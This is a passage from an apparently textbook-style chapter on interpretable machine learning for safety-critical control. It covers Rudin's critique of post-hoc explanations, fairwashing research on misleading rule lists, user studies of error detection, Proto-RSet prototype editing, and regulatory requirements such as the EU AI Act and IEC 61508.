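Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop several of the rule learners described earlier, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models that are readable in the first place for important decisions, instead of relying on separate explanations. Some premises of her argument are stronger than others.

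Rudin first argues that opaque models are often not accurate enough to justify using them over interpretable ones when the data is structured and has meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Her team improved accuracy more by correcting the data, which interpretable results helped them do. The rule lists for criminal records and strokes support her argument, since they lost little or no accuracy. However, the compact fuzzy rules in an earlier comparison were about five points less accurate than the best method, so engineers need to check the difference in accuracy for each problem.

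Rudin then argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she says that people who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model. When both are available, a program can partly solve this by running them on the same input and discarding the explanation whenever their outputs differ.

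That check doesn't address her next point, that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A copy that uses race could match most of its predictions, but "this person is high risk because they are black" would be a false account of how the model works. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In a plant, the same mistake could lead engineers to fix the wrong cause. If a copy uses pressure where the network uses temperature, they might recalibrate the pressure gauge, which won't correct the network.

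Explanations may also leave out too much. Many image explanations highlight the pixels that mattered most, which shows where the evidence is in the image but not how the network used it. Rudin shows a picture of a dog in which nearly the same pixels are highlighted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

Her remaining points are practical. A judge can't easily adjust an opaque score for facts it omits, and may not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Developers who add a second model to explain the first have to debug both. And if each of the 130 or so answers COMPAS needs had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one. This last point is an objection to long questionnaires, since a readable points system with 130 items would have the same problem.

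The main reply to Rudin is that raw images and signals don't come with meaningful features. No short rule about the brightness of single pixels will recognise a polyp, so a network has to learn the features, which leaves part of the system unreadable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She argues that designers can still build some interpretability into the network, as in ProtoPNet, but the sufficient reasons computed for such networks show that one classification can depend on hundreds of comparisons with prototypes. Her argument is therefore strongest for plants that measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and much weaker for systems that rely on cameras.

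It also doesn't count against VIPER when the tree replaces the network. Rudin herself sees a use for opaque models during development, for example to find out what performance is possible.

### A list that hides what the model does

The copies described so far were made in good faith, but someone who wants to mislead an auditor can search for a copy that looks better than the original. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how to do this with rule lists. They imagine a company that must explain its opaque model, which treats men and women differently, to people who complain.

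Their program, LaundryML, adapts CORELS. It looks for lists that minimise

(1 − *β*) × disagreement + *β* × unfairness + *λK*

where disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different answers, unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable answers, *K* is the number of rules, and *β* and *λ* set the priorities. For each setting, the program produces 50 lists, and the company can pick the most convenient one.

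Suppose a model accepts 150 of 500 men and 85 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A copy that accepts 36 more women but otherwise gives the same answers agrees with the model on 96.4% of people, yet its gap is only 5.8 points.

| Task | Model's unfairness | List's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high income, by sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Predicting reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

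The income result is worrying because an automated tool for detecting bias ranked sex as the second most important input to the original model but the least important to the rule list. The reoffending result is less convincing because the list gives a different answer from the original model for one person in four, which should make an auditor suspicious.

A dishonest company has even more freedom when it explains a single decision, because its rule list has to match the model for only one person. For every rejected woman that Aïvodji and colleagues considered in the income data, the program found a rule list that also rejected her but had no measured unfairness among similar people.

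In early tests, the lists matched the model slightly less well on people outside the group they were made for, which might have helped detect misleading lists. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading explanations can also work for new people, and even for other models, and concluded that detection would be difficult. They propose calculating the range of unfairness across all high-fidelity explanations. If the range is wide, a company could have chosen almost any figure it liked, so the one it reports is weak evidence of the model's fairness.

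An auditor who can run the original model doesn't need the explanation to measure unfairness. The auditor can find the 13-point gap by comparing the model's outputs for men and women.

Both papers are about fairness, but a similar search would probably work for safety. A company could generate many rule lists that agree with its reactor network on 99% of logged states, then submit one that never outputs "continue" above 200 °C. Few logged states would be that hot, so hiding a dangerous action there would barely affect fidelity.

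## What human reviewers and regulators can check

An auditor who has the reactor's real rule list still has to notice any errors in it. Much of the case for readable classifiers depends on people being able to do this. Researchers have tested this in a few experiments, mostly on volunteers recruited online, and the results are less encouraging than one might expect.

### Tables, trees and rules

Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared ways of printing the same kind of logic in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). They gave inexperienced users problems to solve with decision tables, trees or rules, and measured accuracy, speed and confidence. Tables did best on all three. A decision table gives each combination of conditions its own row, so the reactor's list becomes:

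| Flow (l/min) | Pressure (bar) | Temperature (°C) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | Any | Any | Shut down |
| At least 20 | Over 9 | Over 180 | Shut down |
| At least 20 | Over 9 | At most 180 | Continue |
| At least 20 | At most 9 | Over 200 | Throttle |
| At least 20 | At most 9 | At most 200 | Continue |

The row for "throttle" contains all three facts the action depends on, while the printed rule 3 contains only the temperature. That probably explains much of the table's advantage. But tables grow quickly, since ten sensors with three ranges each have 59,049 combinations and a table can merge only some of them.

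Long rule sets need a summary. *Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (Adilova, Kamp and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that merges similar rules into broader ones, which describe the original set without replacing it. Suppose a controller has the rules "continue up to 170 °C" and "continue from 170 to 180 °C". The program merges them into "continue up to 180 °C". If a third rule shuts the reactor down between 175 and 178 °C when the pressure is over 12 bar, the merged rule covers that rule incorrectly. The merged rule's coherence coefficient is the share of the rules it covers, including itself, that it covers correctly. In this example it is 3/4. The user sets the lowest coefficient allowed.

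A reader can trace each merged rule back to the rules it combines, which would help with a rule set like British Petroleum's 2,500 rules. But the coefficient counts rules regardless of what they do. In this example the only exception is the shutdown, so an auditor should ask for a list of every exception that leads to a safety action.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

The largest of these studies tested whether people who can see a model's logic catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

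People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. However, they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following them would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers tested error detection with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, far more than buyers would pay. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers scaled the prices down to ordinary American levels.

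In a third experiment, the difference disappeared when people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in a fourth experiment they warned some participants that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights again did worse when there was no warning, but the groups did not differ significantly when there was one.

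The participants were ordinary people pricing apartments, and the model was a formula, so the result may not apply to an engineer with a rule list. The researchers found the three-bathroom case by reading their own formula and noticing how much it would overvalue bathrooms. Readability therefore helped them search in advance for inputs that would break the model, even though it hindered participants who had to judge one answer after another. For the reactor, this suggests giving the rules to the auditor and giving the night operator a warning when a state is unusual.

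### Rules against examples

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples directly. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose insulin doses with a computer's advice. One kind of explanation gave a rule, such as that the advice is a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would be a normal dose above 30. The other kind gave two past cases. Yesterday it was 7 degrees and a lower dose proved correct, and two months ago it was 31 degrees and a normal dose did. A control group got no explanation.

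Van der Waa and colleagues expected rules to improve understanding and examples to persuade. Rules did improve people's understanding of the system a little. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice, even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. The researchers think this is because each explanation covered only one decision and didn't say why temperature should affect the dose. A patient who knows that the system's threshold is 10 degrees still can't tell whether that threshold is medically right, just as a reader of the reactor's list can't tell whether 200 °C should have been 190 °C.

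### Whether people see the same resemblance

Prototype networks require more judgment from the reader, who has to decide whether two pictures are alike in the way the network treated them as alike. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of 50 people each on four kinds of image explanation. Two of the four came from prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree is a decision tree in which each test checks for a prototype. The pictures were of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

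In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. Suppose a ProtoPNet is right 90% of the time and people act only on the predictions they accept. At these rates, they would accept about 71% of all predictions, and 7.5% of those would be wrong, compared with 10% if they acted on every prediction. They would also reject more than a quarter of the correct predictions.

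In a harder task, people saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. On images the network had classified correctly, they chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. People answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with trees wasn't the cause of the low ProtoTree score. For ProtoTree, people's ratings of how similar the matched patches were had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's similarity scores.

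People still liked the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as driving. Taken literally, these answers mean that people would accept many more errors where errors matter most, in exchange for explanations that barely helped them find errors. Most would probably change their answer if they had to live with those errors.

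Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised this study for covering only two prototype networks and one dataset, and for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. They tested six networks on birds, cars and animals, and asked simpler questions of people who had first passed a qualifying test. The table shows how often people found a prototype acceptable, found it similar to the patch it matched, and correctly guessed the network's answer.

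| Network | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The middle column is worrying because more than half the time, people didn't think the matching part of the new image showed the same thing as TesNet's prototype, even though they could usually see what the prototype showed. This result agrees with the earlier study's, though the methods differed.

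The high scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. Each prototype came with a number for its class, so people could guess the network's answer by finding the most common number near the top of the list. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every image for which the ten best matches were not enough to reproduce the network's answer, which left only 12% of the bird images for ProtoPool. Soria and colleagues use hundreds of comparisons to guarantee an answer, which is a stricter test than reproducing it. So people can follow a prototype network's arithmetic without agreeing with any of the comparisons it uses.

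Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, identify the highlighted patches as the weak point, because they may not show what the network responded to. They suggest training a network on images with an artificial mark that gives the class away, then checking whether the prototypes show the mark. They also recommend deleting parts of an image to see whether the score falls, but warn that the tester has to delete every copy of the part being tested. If a prototype represents a car tyre and the tester hides only one tyre, the network will match the prototype to another.

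Most of these participants were laypeople. Better evidence for hospitals comes from Alina Barnett and colleagues, who reported in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that an interpretable network improved clinicians' classification of EEG patterns. But any accurate network could have that effect, even without explanations. To show that the explanations helped, a study would also need a group of clinicians who see only the network's answers.

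### After a reviewer finds a fault

Finding a fault is useful only if someone can repair it, which can be easy with a short rule list. The reactor's list keeps the plant running at 150 °C and 13 bar, so an engineer might add a rule just before the default: "else if pressure is over 12 bar, shut down". The proof that the reactor now always shuts down above 12 bar has three cases. If the flow is under 20, rule 1 shuts it down. If the temperature is over 180 °C, rule 2 shuts it down, because the pressure is also above that rule's 9 bar threshold. Otherwise the temperature is too low for the throttling rule to fire, so the new rule applies. The engineer also has to recheck the older property, that the reactor never continues above 200 °C. It still holds because the new rule never outputs "continue".

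Many repairs need information that the rules don't contain, as with the asthma rule and the Slovenian steel works' tree. If bad labels caused the fault, it is better to correct the labels and relearn the rules, which may change every rule in the list.

Another option is to switch to a different model that fits the data about as well. Such models form the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose loss on the training data is at most some limit *θ*. For example, suppose the best rule list for the 1,000 reactor runs has two rules and makes 45 errors. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, its loss is 0.045 + 0.02 = 0.065. If the engineers set *θ* at 0.07, the set also includes two-rule lists with at most 50 errors and three-rule lists with at most 40.

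If several pressure limits fit the logs equally well, for example, an engineer would reasonably choose the lowest. But models in the set can behave differently, and the list with 50 errors and the list with 40 might give different answers for as many as 90 of the 1,000 runs.

### Removing a prototype without retraining

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to ProtoPNet. Normally, someone who finds a bad prototype has to ask a specialist to retrain the network with an extra penalty, which can take days and may not work. The paper's tool, Proto-RSet, prepares a large set of alternative models in advance.

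The Rashomon set of a whole neural network is far too complicated to compute. The program therefore keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and varies only the weights that turn similarities into class scores. It also lets each prototype count only towards its own class, which shrinks the main table of numbers by a factor of 40,000 for a network with 200 classes. Near the best weights *w*\*, the loss rises approximately as a quadratic function, so the acceptable weights *w* are those for which

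½(*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ*H*(*w* − *w*\*) ≤ *θ* − (loss at *w*\*)

Here *H* is a matrix that describes how fast the loss rises when the weights change, alone or together. The weights of the acceptable models fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero. If no point in the ellipsoid has that weight at zero, every acceptable model uses the prototype, and the program reports this to the user.

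A small example shows why this works better than just deleting the prototype. Suppose two prototypes respond to nearly the same images and both have a weight of 1. If their weights change by *a* and *b*, the loss rises by

½(*a*² + 1.8*ab* + *b*²)

Deleting the first prototype makes *a* equal to −1. If the second weight stays the same, the loss rises by 0.5. If the second weight increases by 0.9, the loss rises by only 0.095, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows the deletion. If the two prototypes responded to unrelated images, there would be no 1.8*ab* term to reduce the loss, and the program would not allow the deletion. A user can also set a minimum weight for a prototype. If the user's requirements leave no acceptable model, the program can add new candidate prototypes taken from random patches of the training images.

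Preparing the set took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of network and dataset, and each later removal took a few seconds at most. Donnelly and colleagues then tested the tool with 31 people recruited online. They put coloured squares on the training images of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, so that the network learned to recognise some birds by their squares. They asked the participants to remove every prototype that focused on a square. The table compares ways of carrying out the participants' requests.

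| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 |
| Set them to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| Retrain the network (ProtoPDebug) | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 on average, but very variable |

Retraining the last layer produced almost as accurate a model as Proto-RSet and was only four times slower. However, retraining can give removed prototypes some weight again, whereas Proto-RSet guarantees that they stay removed. The whole job took a person 33.6 minutes on average, so most of the time went to looking at pictures.

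The reviewers also disagreed about what to remove. They removed 81 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 45. They were looking for brightly coloured squares, which should be among the easiest faults to see. Two radiologists looking for subtler faults might produce quite different networks, and the program would accept both.

On a set of skin-lesion images, Donnelly and colleagues found that ten of 21 prototypes duplicated others or focused on something besides the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program blocked removal of the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They rightly present this as a useful warning, but it also means that the classifier depends heavily on a prototype that seemed medically irrelevant. An auditor should therefore investigate the images before anyone uses the classifier on patients.

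The classifier needs to be verified again after every edit. In one example, removing a single bird prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different one. A proof that a certain set of similarities guarantees the answer depends on those weights, so it no longer holds after the edit. A proven limit on how far the embedding can move still holds, because the edit doesn't change the network. The program's own guarantee relies on the quadratic approximation and covers only the average loss on the training images. It doesn't cover any particular image or a plant that the edited classifier controls.

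### What laws and standards require

The main rules for safety-critical systems in Europe and the United States require evidence about the system, but none requires an interpretable model. An interpretable model can supply some of that evidence with less effort.

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Their developers must document the system's general logic, the main design choices, and how they obtained and labelled the training data. The system must log events automatically, and companies must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A printed rule list helps document the logic, but the experiments on apartments and insulin suggest that it may not protect people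 from automation bias.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in the supply of gas or electricity, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate. Chemical reactors are not among the listed uses, so the example controller would count as high-risk only if it belonged to one of those regulated products. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial change. For systems that keep learning, changes that the developer specified in advance and included in the first assessment are exempt.

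The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. In nonbinding guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan describe the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A hospital that wanted to edit prototypes with a tool like Proto-RSet would probably need the manufacturer to include such edits in a plan. In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance, likewise nonbinding, on what to submit for devices that use AI, including a description of the model, its data and its performance.

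American law favours readable software in one case. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A seven-line list of stroke risks makes that condition easier to meet. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, even if it explains its results with good prototypes.

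For industrial plants, the basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. It applies to the whole life of a safety function, from the written requirements to later modifications, and defines four safety integrity levels. At level 2, a function that rarely has to act must fail dangerously on fewer than one in 100 of the occasions when it is needed. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 consecutive occasions without a failure. Reading the rules does not reduce that number, because the limit also covers failures of sensors and valves. The standard also lists formal proof among its techniques for verifying software, and highly recommends it at level 4. The proofs about trees and rule lists could be used for this purpose. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4, which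 would be a problem for a controller that rewrites its own rules.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I, Class II needs additional methods to show that the system has the required properties, and no known methods are enough for Class III. Unlike a camera network with 2,000 prototypes, a short rule list that no longer learns looks like a good candidate for Class I once an engineer has written it as ordinary code. The standards would still apply to how the engineers arrived at the rules. The report sets no requirements, but its publishers have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it.

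### An audit file for the reactor

An audit file collects this evidence in one place. The table shows a possible file for the reactor's original four rules. The two properties and their results come from the earlier proofs, and the other entries are invented.

| Item | Entry | Does readability supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Never continue above 200 °C; always shut down above 12 bar | No, though reading the rules may reveal a missing requirement |
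| Data origin | 1,000 logged runs, who labelled them, and when operators stepped in by hand | No |
| Rules | The four rules, the same logic as a decision table, and the code that runs them | Yes, except for checking that the code matches |
| Proofs | The 200 °C requirement holds. The 12 bar requirement fails at 150 °C, 13 bar and 30 l/min | Partly, because simple thresholds keep the proofs short |
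| Assumptions | Error limits for each sensor, calibration dates, and the plant model behind any proof about the whole loop | No |
| Alarms for unfamiliar inputs | Warn the operator if a reading is outside the range in the logs, such as a pressure over 11 bar | No |
| Operation records | Readings, the rule that fired, the action, and any override | Partly, because anyone can retrace a decision from the readings |
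| Change log | Each edit, its reason, who approved it, and which proofs they ran again | Partly, because it is easy to see which rule changed |

Readability fully supplies only part of the evidence in one row of the table. For three more rows, it makes the evidence easier to produce and lets an outsider check the developer's claims. Companies will probably give the least detail on data origin, since nobody may have recorded when operators stepped in, and the rules look the same whether or not anyone did.

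The alarm needs its own entry because the rule list returns an output for every input, even 150 °C and 30 bar. It also has the most direct experimental support of any item, since a simple warning in the apartment study removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights.

The file could also record how well the reviewers find faults. Before an audit, someone could plant a few known faults in copies of the rule list, such as a swapped threshold or a rule that can never fire, and count how many the reviewers find. If they miss half the planted faults in a list of four rules, their approval is weak evidence that the real list is sound.
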